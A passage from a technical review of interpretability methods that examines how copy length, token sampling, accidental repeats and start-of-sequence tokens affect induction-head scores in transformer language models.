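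Bajaj and colleagues' scores for copies of 1,000 tokens are harder to reconcile with dilution. The averages over all heads range from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the base version of Mistral-7B, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.14. With equal competitors, an average head would need a lead of 6.3 to 7.5 to score this high. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.34, whereas only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reached 0.3 in Crosbie and Shutova's fifty-token test.

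Dilution should push scores the other way, so the two studies probably didn't compute the same quantity. One set of scores may come from taking the TransformerLens detector's absolute differences, averaging them per row with the first position ignored, and subtracting the result from 1. That would give nearly every head a high score, and a head that put all its attention on the first position would get 0.5 without matching anything. This is only a guess, because the paper gives the ordinary two-copy formula.

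### Distance to the target

A longer copy could also lower a head's score by reducing D itself, if the head matches less well over long distances. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tested for this in a two-layer attention-only model. It used 13-token sequences in which a token A appeared three times, followed first by B, then by C, and finally ending the sequence. The model gave B and C about the same probability when the second A was far from the end. Once the second A was within four tokens of the end, C became clearly more likely, and the induction head also attended more to C.

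The same head also favoured recent positions in ordinary random sequences of 7 and 48 tokens, although the pattern was noisy at 48. In a two-copy test, about two-thirds of the competitors are more recent than the target. Lengthening the copies would therefore lower the score of a head with this bias more than the equal-competitor formula predicts.

The trend persisted without the model's positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. The post tentatively attributes the trend to the first layer, where most heads output an average over all earlier tokens. An average of unrelated vectors shrinks as more are included. If the vectors have equal length, the average would be about a fifth as large at position 50 as at position 2. The post covers one head in a very small model and doesn't report induction scores at different sequence lengths.

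Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention logit depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. Attention does not necessarily fade with distance. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites work on Gemma-7B that found that the fast rotations support heads that attend by position, while the slow ones carry meaning. It adds that earlier studies of induction heads neglected rotary encoding.

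Two results suggest that strong induction heads in rotary models depend little on distance. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes the strength of a head's coupling to rotary position from its weights. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores on repeated random sequences had weaker coupling, with rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always among the 7% to 30% of heads with the weakest coupling. This makes a large loss of D in those heads less likely, although the correlation doesn't show what happens to a score when the copy gets longer.

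The other result comes from Oskin, who compared the attention a head gave to induction targets with its average attention to tokens at the same distance. The preference for induction targets hardly changed when he counted only tokens at least 65 positions back. In one head of layer 18, targets after a match of three or more tokens received 147 times the average attention, and the restriction changed this ratio by no more than 1. Dividing by the average at each distance cancels any general decline in attention with distance. The result therefore shows that the head still attends more to a distant match than to other tokens at that distance, but not how much attention the match receives.

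Models with learned absolute positions have a stricter limit because they have no trained vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence. When Singh and colleagues used such positions in their small models, accuracy fell from perfect to near chance as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. All the copies therefore have to fit within that length, or a low score may only reflect untrained positions.

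### Heads with a local window

Some heads can't attend to the target when it is too far back in the sequence. The larger models that Olsson and colleagues studied, with up to 13 billion parameters, had both dense heads, which can attend to any earlier token, and local heads, which can attend only to tokens within a fixed window. Some current models use the same restriction, usually called sliding-window attention.

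A head scores exactly zero on two copies of N tokens if its attention window is too short to reach the target, N − 1 positions back, however well it matches tokens at shorter distances. For example, a head that can look back 128 positions could score 1 on copies of 50 tokens but must score 0 on copies of 200. That zero would look the same as the score of a dense head that never does induction.

Averaging over different copy lengths limits the score a local head can get. If a head can look back at most 100 positions, Bansal and colleagues' procedure would give it zero on every copy longer than 101 tokens. Only 39 of the procedure's hundred copy lengths are short enough, so even if the head scored perfectly on those, its average couldn't exceed 0.39 and would just miss a cutoff of 0.4.

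When a local head's window reaches the target, it reduces dilution by limiting how many positions share the attention. On copies of 1,000 tokens, a dense head's last queries spread attention over nearly 2,000 positions, while those of a head with a window of 1,024 spread it over about half as many. With D = 6, the calculated weight on the target at the end of the sequence is 0.17 for the dense head and 0.28 for the local one. Length can therefore change how heads rank in a model that has both kinds.

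Olsson and colleagues don't give the size of their windows. With their short copies, a window that reaches back fewer than 24 positions would exclude the nearest target, and a longer one could still exclude the older targets, which lie 49 and 74 positions back. Studies that select a percentage of heads should also report whether they count local heads that can't reach the target, since counting them increases the number selected without adding any real candidates.

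### What extra copies add

Adding copies lengthens the sequence but also adds correct targets. On average, there is one target per 1.5N visible positions in copy 2 and one per 1.17N in copy 4. If all targets have the same lead D, the total attention weight on them therefore rises slightly. For D = 6, going from two copies to four raises this total from 0.85 to 0.86 with 50 tokens per copy, and from 0.21 to 0.24 with 1,000. Copy length therefore matters far more than the number of copies, provided that the score sums over all matches.

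In a roughly parallel case, *LongGuard* lengthened the text by repeating the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, and the passage received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250. The decline in its other test therefore came from the filler, not from length itself.

Extra copies also give some heads a longer run of tokens to match. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for a generalised induction head that compares several preceding tokens instead of one. In trained models, Olsson and colleagues often observed heads that loosely matched several preceding tokens, and Adam Scherlis found a stricter form of this in his two-layer models. When he added two-token matches to his simple replacement rule for an induction head, the rule recovered a further 10% of the lost performance.

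These heads are at a disadvantage at the start of the second copy. In the five-token example, the second A follows E, while the first A has no random token before it, so only one token matches. At the second B, two tokens match, and at the second C, three. A head that needs m matching tokens can't find the target on the first m − 1 queries, which lowers its highest possible score by about (m − 1)/N.

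In the third copy, A again follows E, as it did at the start of the second copy, so the head can find a full match immediately. Extra copies therefore spread the loss over more queries:

| Tokens the head must match | Two copies of 25 | Four copies of 25 | Two copies of 50 | Two copies of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

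Longer copies increase dilution but reduce this warm-up loss, because a smaller share of the queries lacks a full match. The two effects nearly cancel for a head with D = 6 that needs five matching tokens, which would score about 0.77 on two copies of 25 tokens and about 0.78 on two copies of 50.

These figures assume that a head ignores shorter matches completely, but most heads seem to respond somewhat to short matches and more strongly to longer ones. Oskin found 107 heads in Mistral-7B whose attention to the target after a one-token match was at least three times their average at that distance. In 101 of them, this ratio grew by a factor of at least 1.5 with longer matches. In the layer 18 head, it rose from 21 after one matching token to 176 after two, then fell to 147 after three or more. If we treat the first increase as an 8.5-fold change in e^D, a head that normally puts 0.9 of its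 attention on the target would put about 0.5 there on the first query of the second copy. On fifty-token copies, that would lower its score by less than 0.01.

A longer match also stops helping after a few tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* studied the same two-layer model as the post on recency. Each prompt contained two passages with the same middle but different first and last tokens, followed by the first passage again without its last token. The model had to use the opening token to predict the missing one correctly. The correct token's logit minus the wrong one's was 2.65 for passages of three tokens, 0.32 for five and −0.14 for six.

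The induction head in that model gets its wider context from a first-layer head that attends to the previous four or five tokens. After the first few queries of the second copy, the matching run is longer than those four or five tokens, so a third or fourth copy would help only at the start of each copy.

A one-token match can be a weak cue. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a single word from the middle of the list. The word before it was different this time, as it is for the first token of a second copy. Among the four base models, Gemma-2-9b gave the correct next word the highest probability, 0.07, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it only 0.001. These output probabilities depend on the whole model, so they don't show what any one induction head attended to.

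Extra copies may even hurt heads that use another mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence that an earlier head looks up the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head then attends one place after it. Two copies leave only one position to look up, but with four, the earlier head may attend to several occurrences and pass on a blend of their positions, which could make the target harder to find. Scoring GPT-2's heads on two, three and four copies of the same tokens would show whether this happens.

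## Token sampling and accidental repeats

A head can score differently on two sequences of the same length if the random tokens come from different pools. The pool affects how well the model has learned each token and, together with the copy length, determines how often a token repeats within one copy. No experiment appears to have isolated either effect, but the second is easy to calculate.

### What each pool lets in

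Researchers draw tokens from the whole vocabulary, from the middle of the frequency range or from a list of common tokens, and a few also require all the tokens in a copy to be different. Some don't say which tokens they draw from. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, specifies only a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens.

Olsson and colleagues point out that the induction rule applies whatever A and B are, so a head can follow it on sequences unlike its training data. In principle, then, the choice of token pool shouldn't affect the score. But they add that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B. Such a head's score would depend on how much of the pool it covers. For example, a head that matched all word-like tokens perfectly and no others would score 0.7 on a pool in which 30% of the tokens were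 not word-like.

Drawing tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary makes the rarest token as likely as "the". The draw can also include special tokens, such as the end-of-document marker. If that marker lands in the middle of a sequence, the model may treat the rest as a new text and attend less to the first copy. This should hardly affect the average induction score, because any one special token appears in only about 0.1% of fifty-token copies drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000.

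Some models have larger blocks of entries that training never used. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of the tokenisers of coding models, notes that CodeGemma reserves a set of "unused" tokens. Qwen 2.5 Coder has unused embedding vectors (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model) beyond the end of its known vocabulary. A draw that excludes nothing, like the one in *induction experiment*, can include such entries. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) excludes one special token, the start-of-sequence token, from the random part of the sequences it uses to measure attention to the previous token.

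Many tokenisers also contain byte fragments, which are pieces of a character's encoding with no meaning of their own. In ordinary text, a fragment nearly always appears next to the other pieces of its character, but random sampling puts it between unrelated tokens. Early heads that normally join the pieces might then interfere with the information about the preceding token that an induction head needs, though nobody seems to have tested this.

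Under-trained tokens, which the model hardly saw in training, are probably the larger problem. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually train the tokeniser separately, on less data than the model. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data can therefore enter the vocabulary but barely appear in the model's data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the embeddings of such tokens as geometrically isolated and the model's behaviour on them as unpredictable. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters. In StarCoder2, a coding model with a smaller vocabulary, 44% are variable names or parts of them.

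*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found 1,070 tokens that cause abnormal behaviour in all the Llama 2 models it tested. That is 3.3% of their 32,000-token vocabulary, so a uniform draw of fifty tokens would include 1.7 of them on average. The models share a tokeniser, but the overlap between them was only about a third, so a list of tokens to avoid in one model may not suit a larger or smaller version.

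These tokens could weaken matching because the weights that record the preceding token and compare it with the query developed on tokens that appeared in training. Those weights may transmit an unfamiliar embedding poorly, which would reduce the target's lead in attention logits. On fifty-token copies, a fall in the lead from 6 to 4 cuts the calculated attention weight on the target from 0.85 to 0.42. If this happened at 3.3% of queries, the head's score would drop by only 0.014. Complete failure at those queries would lower the score by at most 0.033.

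Excluding the least common 4% of tokens (1,280 in a vocabulary of 32,000), as Crosbie and Shutova do, should remove many of these. Whether it removes the right ones depends on the text used to count frequencies. Pouw and colleagues apply the same rule but don't name that text. TransformerLens uses a cruder filter, drawing only tokens numbered 1,000 to 9,999. GPT-2's tokeniser numbers single bytes first, then longer tokens in the order it created them, which roughly follows their frequency. This range therefore leaves out both the single bytes and the rarest strings.

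Using a list of common tokens avoids poorly trained ones but reintroduces tokens that are related in meaning. For example, Bajaj and colleagues note that a model may predict "sky" after "blue" whatever the order of the list. In their recall experiment, they averaged over 5,000 random orders to cancel such effects. They don't say whether they did anything similar for the induction score.

### Evidence on familiar and unfamiliar tokens

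No published study appears to report induction scores by token frequency. The closest evidence is on task performance. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) studies whether a model can complete a task from its context alone, whatever the embeddings of the tokens involved. It describes rare tokens, roughly the least frequent 10%, as intermediate between fully trained tokens and tokens with random embeddings. When its training method taught models to handle random embeddings, performance on rare tokens recovered too. This suggests that models can learn to match unfamiliar tokens but don't always do so, though it doesn't show how individual heads behave.

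*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that rare tokens, meaning those GPT-2 small is unlikely to generate, tend to have larger unembedding vectors. These vectors convert the model's internal state into logits. GPT-2 also uses them to represent tokens at its input, so the position information added to a larger vector is relatively weaker. This might affect heads that find their target by position, but the paper doesn't test this mechanism.

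A uniform draw can still identify heads that matter. Fedorchenko and Alumäe scored heads on tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, then blocked the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to speech. The speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 3.3–3.6% to 7.1–8.3% with Llama 3.2-3B, and from about 4% to 23–54% with Gemma 2-2B. Blocking ten random heads from the same layers barely changed the error rate. Penzai's documentation warns that uniformly drawn tokens confuse Gemma. The ranking evidently still identified important heads in Gemma, but the scores themselves could have been lower than on familiar tokens.

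Anyone who has run the test could check this without rerunning the model. The score is an average over queries, so they could group the queries by the frequency of their token and average each group separately. Repeating this with the frequency of the target token would help, because a head might match a rare A well and still attend less to a rare B.

### Text and speech tokens in one model

Pouw and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison of token pools. They tested SpiritLM on text tokens, speech tokens (each representing 25 milliseconds of audio) and a mixture of the two, changing only the pool between tests. The scores were distributed similarly across heads in all three tests, but their strength varied.

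This is reassuring for a study that ranks heads, but not for one that uses a fixed cutoff, because the same head could pass on one kind of token and fail on another. The paper plots the scores but doesn't report averages for the three inputs or the overlap between their highest-scoring heads, so the size of the risk is unknown.

They also scored the original Llama-2-7B, whose scores on text were generally higher than SpiritLM's. SpiritLM's further training on speech may have weakened induction, although the authors say this needs checking. If so, a comparison between SpiritLM's scores and those of a text model reflects training history as well as the choice of tokens.

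The paper's top 50 heads for speech and top 50 for text overlap by half, but both groups came from 120 well-formed text-to-speech prompts rather than from this test's random tokens. In such prompts, speech and text tokens differ in how often they recur, how far apart the recurrences are and what the task requires of them. Any of these differences could change the ranking, so this overlap doesn't show that changing the random pool would replace half of the top 50.

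The division is probably not just noise. Removing only the 25 heads unique to the speech group lowered performance about as much as removing all 50. Removing the heads unique to the text group had less effect. However, the task was to produce speech, which favours heads that match speech tokens.

The absolute scores on those prompts are also hard to compare between speech and text. A head's score for each type of token is the sum of its attention at tokens that have occurred before, divided by the number of all tokens of that type, including those that have not. The type whose tokens repeat more often therefore gets higher scores. This doesn't affect how heads rank within each type, which determines the two groups.

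### How often tokens repeat by chance

When each of the N tokens in a copy is an independent draw from a pool of V tokens, the chance that a given token also occurs elsewhere in the copy is:

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{N-1} \approx \frac{N-1}{V}$$

The approximation works when the pool is much larger than the copy. To see what a repeat does to a score, take the copy A B A C D, followed by the same five tokens again:

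```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
token      A  B  A  C  D  A  B  A  C  D
```

The query at position 6 is an A with two earlier matches, at positions 1 and 3. The score counts only attention to position 2, four places back. A head that splits its attention evenly between the tokens that follow the two matches puts 1/2 on position 2 and 1/2 on the C at position 4.

The A at position 8 has three earlier matches because position 6 now counts too. The scored target, position 4, gets 1/3. The average over the two queries is 5/12, whereas a head with perfect scores elsewhere would normally get 1. Each affected position loses 7/12, or about 0.58, on average.

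Multiplying this by p gives the expected loss for a two-copy score. The table's values are calculated, not measured, and ignore tokens that occur three or more times in a copy. The last column gives the share of queries in the first copy whose token has already occurred.

| Tokens per copy | Pool size | Chance that a token recurs in its copy | Expected score loss | First-copy queries with an earlier match |
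|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,257 (all of GPT-2's vocabulary) | 0.1% | 0.0006 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 9,000 (the TransformerLens range) | 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50,257 | 2% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 18% | 0.11 | 9% |
| 25 | 64 (a toy vocabulary) | 31% | 0.18 | 17% |

The drop in score is far too small to matter in the usual fifty-token test, but it becomes important for long repeated sequences of common tokens and for toy models with tiny vocabularies. In the last row, a perfect head would score about 0.82, or 0.81 if triples are included. Two toy models with equally good heads but different vocabulary sizes would therefore get different scores.

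Bajaj and colleagues don't say how large their pool of common tokens was or whether a token could occur twice in a copy of 1,000. If they shuffled a list of 1,000 different tokens, there were no repeats. If they drew each token independently from that list, 63% of the tokens in a copy would have occurred in it more than once, and a perfect head that split its attention evenly would have scored only 0.58. They probably avoided repeats, since their recall tests used 500 common words in random order and lists of 14 letters drawn without replacement.

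Accidental repeats lower a real head's score less than a perfect head's because some of the real head's attention already goes to irrelevant positions. An extra match takes weight from those positions as well as from the scored target. With 1,000 tokens per copy and a pool of 5,000, a head whose targets have a lead of 8 in attention logits would fall from 0.67 to 0.61, and a head with a lead of 6 would fall from 0.21 to 0.20. Repeats therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak heads without changing their order, provided that the heads all split their attention in the same way.

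### How the head and the scoring rule change the loss

Saanum and Schulz found that some heads favour the latest or the earliest match. An even split of attention is still a reasonable starting point, because the head in *'Recency bias' in an induction head* attended only slightly more to the later of two successors.

The scoring rule also matters. Code written for two copies usually measures attention along a fixed diagonal, N − 1 positions back. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) instead averages attention to the token after the first occurrence. The two rules agree when every token in a copy is different. In the example above, they disagree at position 8, where the diagonal rule measures attention to the C at position 4 and the other rule measures attention to the B at position 2. The table gives the calculated loss per affected position for ideal heads.

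| Scoring rule | Even split | Always the latest match | Always the earliest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed diagonal | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Token after the first occurrence | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sum over all earlier matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head that always uses the latest match scores zero at the affected positions, because the other occurrence of A is always more recent than the one the score counts. With the toy vocabulary, it would score 0.69 on the fixed diagonal, compared with 0.84 for a head that always uses the earliest match. Accidental repeats change the ranking in this case, even though both heads follow the induction rule at every query.

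Accidental repeats lower the induction score much less for heads that match several preceding tokens. At position 8 of the example, the query A follows B. The A at position 3 also follows B, while those at positions 1 and 6 don't, so a head that compares two tokens can find the right match. It can pick the wrong one only if the same pair occurs twice in the copy. The chance that a given pair recurs is about (N − 1)/V², or 0.004% for 1,000 tokens from a pool of 5,000 and 0.6% for the toy vocabulary.

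Most heads probably fall between these extremes. In Oskin's Mistral-7B head, a second matching token produces a roughly eightfold gain. If we treat that gain as a difference in weight between competing matches, the right target gets 8/9 of the attention at the first affected query and 8/10 at the second, so the average loss is 0.16 instead of 0.58.

Accidental repeats therefore favour heads that use more context. They also make the two-copy test slightly more informative than it was meant to be, since a test without accidental repeats can't distinguish these heads from heads that match only one token. But these repeats are rare and uncontrolled, so they are a poor way to measure the difference. Saanum and colleagues tested for it deliberately, using shuffled sequences to separate adaptive from static heads.

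### Repeats in the first copy

Researchers often use the first copy as a baseline because the model should have nothing to copy there, but accidental repeats undermine this. At position 3 of the example, A appears for the second time, and B followed it the first time, so an induction head should attend to position 2. The score doesn't count that row, even though this is induction. Anyone using the first copy to measure how a head behaves without a match would therefore include some queries that do have one. With the toy vocabulary, a head that normally puts all its attention on the first position would appear to put only 83% there.

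Accidental repeats can also raise prediction error in the first copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which tests models with a built-in copying component, describes the first half of a repeated random sequence as unpredictable and every token of the second half as predictable by copying. With independent uniform draws, the first half remains unpredictable even if tokens repeat, because after A B has appeared, B is no more likely than any other token to follow the next A. Induction makes predictions there worse. If a model gives B a probability of 0.5 after the second A, the probabilities of the other tokens are roughly halved, and the error at that position rises by about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2).

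Such mistakes would add about 0.12 to the average error over the toy model's first copy and exaggerate the improvement in the second copy. For 1,000 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, they would add less than 0.01. In the second copy, an accidentally repeated token still has a correct continuation, but matching that token alone is not enough to find it.

### Drawing without replacement

Shuffling the pool of tokens and taking the first N prevents exact repeats within a copy. In PyTorch, `randperm` produces such a shuffle, while `randint` draws each token independently. Pouw and colleagues exclude repeats, which matters more for their speech tokens than for their text tokens because speech vocabularies are usually much smaller. With a vocabulary of 500 speech tokens, for example, about 9% of the tokens in a fifty-token copy would appear more than once if each were drawn independently.

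Sampling without replacement has few drawbacks. The pool must contain at least N tokens, so a toy vocabulary of 64 can't supply a copy of 100. The first copy also becomes slightly more predictable, since a model could learn to rule out tokens it has already seen. This effect is negligible for 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257, but if the copy is a shuffle of an entire 1,000-token pool, the last token is fully determined by the others.

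Discarding sequences that contain an accidental repeat works only for short copies. About 98% of fifty-token copies drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary have no repeats, but only about one in 22,000 copies of 1,000 tokens has none. For existing results, a researcher can instead leave the affected queries out of the average.

None of these methods removes near-repeats. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, or with and without a capital letter. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such heads could divide their attention between "Cat" and "cat" even if no token occurs twice within a copy. A copy of 1,000 common tokens probably contains many such pairs, while a copy of 50 tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary usually contains few or none.

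## The start-of-sequence token and attention to the first position

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 at every query, even when the head has nothing to match. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first position, making it an attention sink. A start-of-sequence token (BOS) fills that position with a marker that has no content of its own. Without BOS, the first random token fills it, which can change induction scores.

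### Why heads rest on the first position

During the first copy of a repeated sequence, an induction head has no correct target. If it spread its attention over fifty unrelated tokens, it would pass on a blend of irrelevant content. The head is effectively switched off when it puts nearly all its attention on one position whose content never changes, because its output then hardly changes either and the rest of the model can learn to allow for it.

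The first position suits this role because every later query can attend to it, at least in heads without a local window. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) write in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that the main reason for using BOS is to provide such a neutral target.

The Redwood Research replication printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper tested a rule that combined exact matching with this resting attention to the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of an induction head's contribution. A similar test of the previous-token head, using exact attention to the preceding token, recovered 99%. The 65% doesn't show how much attention to the first token contributed, because the rule always included it. Testing exact matching alone would show this.

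A sink also competes with the correct target. Suppose that BOS has an attention logit S higher than that of an ordinary token, and the target's lead is still D. With n ordinary tokens visible, including the target, the target's weight is:

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + e^{S} + n - 1}$$

The table gives calculated values for two copies of fifty tokens, where n is about 75.

| Sink's lead, S | Weight on the sink with no match | Score if D = 6 | Score if D = 8 |
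|---|---|---|---|
| No sink | None | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

To attend mostly to the sink when there is no match and still score well, a head must therefore give the sink more attention than all the ordinary tokens combined, but clearly less than a match. The head with D = 8 and S = 6 meets both conditions.

Differences in S between heads can change their ranking. With the sink, a head with D = 6 and S = 4 scores 0.76 and a head with D = 8 and S = 8 scores 0.49. Without it, and with nothing else changed, they would score 0.85 and 0.98. Selecting the highest-ranked heads therefore doesn't remove the effect of BOS.

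D'Angelo and colleagues derive a similar formula for small transformers trained on Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last few tokens. BOS adds a constant to the total and each earlier match adds another term, so the share of attention on BOS falls as matches accumulate. The number of copies therefore matters more than it does without a sink. For D = 6 and S = 6, going from two copies to four raises the calculated sum over matches from 0.46 to 0.58, but by only 0.01 without the sink.

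### When an ordinary token comes first

Removing BOS doesn't always remove the sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama models create one from whatever token comes first. That token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer's output there comes from one token, while at later positions it averages over several. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the output of the first attention layer has a length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. The MLP layers that follow amplify this difference. Within two layers, the first position has a very large representation that points in almost the same direction whatever the token was.

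This overwrites most of the information about the token itself. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of a sequence from attending to anything earlier was enough to turn it into a sink.

They measured the percentage of heads that put more than 0.3 of their attention on the first position, using 1,024 passages of web text of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Third layer onwards, with BOS | Third layer onwards, without BOS |
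|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

Removing BOS affects the first two layers of the Llama models and hardly changes the rest, but in Mistral it almost eliminates the sink. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention during training. Once the window moved past the start of a text, later tokens could not attend to the first position, so Mistral never learned to use the position itself and depended on the BOS embedding. They add that models with both sliding-window and full-attention layers have first-position sinks only in the full-attention layers. In such a model, BOS could affect heads in only some layers.

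*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swaps BOS with the token at position 16 to separate the effect of the token from that of its position. A sink formed at BOS's new position, but another still formed at the first position. In Llama-2-7B, the sink measure for the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. The strength of this first-position sink after the swap varied across the three models tested.

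Many heads probably respond to the same feature of the attention sink. In the model studied in *the curious case of the bos token*, the representation of BOS has one unusually large value. Increasing that value raised attention to BOS in 99.9% of head-position combinations in layers 4 to 11. Replacing BOS with a token in which this value is smaller could therefore shift the scores of many heads.

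### The first pair of tokens

Overwriting the first token directly impairs induction on repeated sequences. If each copy begins with the tokens A and B, then at the start of the second copy the induction head can find the first B only if an earlier head has recorded that A came before it. That record is missing or wrong if the first position no longer holds usable information about A.

The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* tested the effect of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in a two-layer attention-only model. When a sequence began with BOS, A, B, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after a later A. When the sequence began with A, B, the probability fell to 0.0000072, and the induction head's attention pattern changed accordingly. The author thinks the likely cause is that training sequences began with BOS, so the model never had to handle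 an ordinary token in the first position.

This is the closest published measurement to an induction score with and without BOS, but it covers only one pair of tokens in one very small model. Only the first pair should fail in this way. In the two-copy formula, that failure lowers an otherwise perfect head's score by 1/(N − 1), or about 0.02 for 50-token copies and 0.04 for 25-token copies. The reduction is smaller with more copies, because the second copy contains the same pair at an ordinary position.

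### What Olsson and colleagues reported

The evidence that BOS can matter much more than this comes from a footnote by Olsson and colleagues, who report "anomalously low scores" for some heads without it. They don't identify the heads or models, or say how many heads were affected or how far the scores fell.

Losing the first pair can't explain an anomalously low score, which needs a cause that affects most of the queries. Only three of the 75 queries in each sequence, one in each later copy, are the first token. If a head failed to find the first pair but used the other matches normally, a perfect score would fall by about 1%.

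One possible cause is a sink that is too strong. If a random token in the first position attracted more attention than BOS normally does, it would reduce the attention on the correct target at every query. For a head with D = 6, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the calculated score from 0.76 to 0.12.

Another possible explanation is damage to the previous-token heads, which record the information that induction heads match. In the two-layer model from the blog post, the previous-token head splits most of its attention between BOS and the preceding token, and it attends to BOS because of BOS's embedding. Without that embedding, its attention could spread to other tokens and mix their information into what it records. In larger models, previous-token heads in the first two layers could be affected this way even if the sink recovers by the third layer. The footnote doesn't distinguish between these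 explanations, and neither has been tested directly.

According to the same footnote, BOS was also left out of the copying test by mistake. The omission may matter more there because the test's tokens don't repeat, so an induction head has almost nothing to match and should attend mostly to the first position at most queries. The test would then largely measure whether the head copies an overwritten token, which could make a good copying head look weak. In small attention-only models, the copying score still correlated well with a measure taken directly from the weights, so the mistake didn't make the test useless, but that check doesn't cover the larger models.

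### Which models and libraries use BOS

According to Peng and colleagues, Llama and Mistral models use BOS at the start of every sequence, while Qwen and Pythia models don't. Models without BOS still have attention sinks at the first position. Adding BOS for all four families would give their test sequences the same form, but Qwen and Pythia weren't trained on that format. Omitting it would create the same mismatch with training for Llama and Mistral.

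Software defaults often determine whether a sequence starts with BOS. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated listing of the library's source code, shows that the library adds BOS to text by default, even for models trained without it. The stated reason is that attention heads often use the first token as a resting position and lose information from it, so adding BOS seems to give better results. The default is off for BLOOM models. If a tokeniser has no start-of-sequence token, the library uses the end-of-sequence token instead, so "with BOS" can refer to different tokens in different models.

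Some tokenisers add BOS themselves. TransformerLens detects this by converting an empty string and checking whether any tokens come out, then adds or removes BOS to match the setting. This prevents the most obvious kind of duplication, but three mistakes are still possible:

| What the researcher does | What the model receives | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies token numbers and switches the BOS setting on | No BOS, because the setting applies only to text | N − 1 |
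| Adds BOS to one copy, then repeats the copy | BOS at the start of every copy | N |
| Writes BOS into the text when the tokeniser also adds it | Two BOS tokens at the start | N − 1 |

The first mistake is easy to miss in an induction test because researchers usually draw random token IDs and the code gives no error. The second can reduce a perfect head's score to almost zero if the code still looks N − 1 positions back. The second mistake also puts another BOS in the middle of the sequence, where it can become a second attention sink. The library's documentation warns that off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting, and advises switching it off when converting only part of a prompt.

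A doubled BOS is probably less harmful. When Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two BOS tokens instead of one, its average prediction error on ordinary text rose only from 2.66 to 2.68, and Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 3.22 to 3.27. With eight BOS tokens, the errors were 2.93 and 3.92, respectively. These figures don't measure the effect on individual heads.

The safest method is to repeat the random token IDs first and then add the BOS ID once at the front. Converting the IDs to text so that the library adds BOS is riskier, because the tokeniser may split the text into different tokens. The defaults may also change between versions. The listing describes the older HookedTransformer class, but TransformerLens now recommends TransformerBridge, so a study should name the class and version it used.

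### Why scores could rise or fall

Removing BOS can raise the score by weakening the sink and freeing attention, or lower it by disrupting the matching circuit. A rise seems most likely in Mistral. If an induction head there had D = 6 and S = 6 and lost its sink completely, its calculated score would rise from 0.46 to 0.85, provided that the earlier heads it relies on still worked normally. In Llama, the sink survives in later layers, so most scores might hardly change, apart from the effect of losing the first pair. The two-layer model and Olsson and colleagues' footnote both suggest that the score would fall.

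Peng and colleagues also found that removing BOS raised prediction error on ordinary text from 2.66 to 2.79 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 2.44 to 2.39 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. The lower error in Mistral doesn't imply higher induction scores, but it does give a reason not to assume that removing BOS harms every model.

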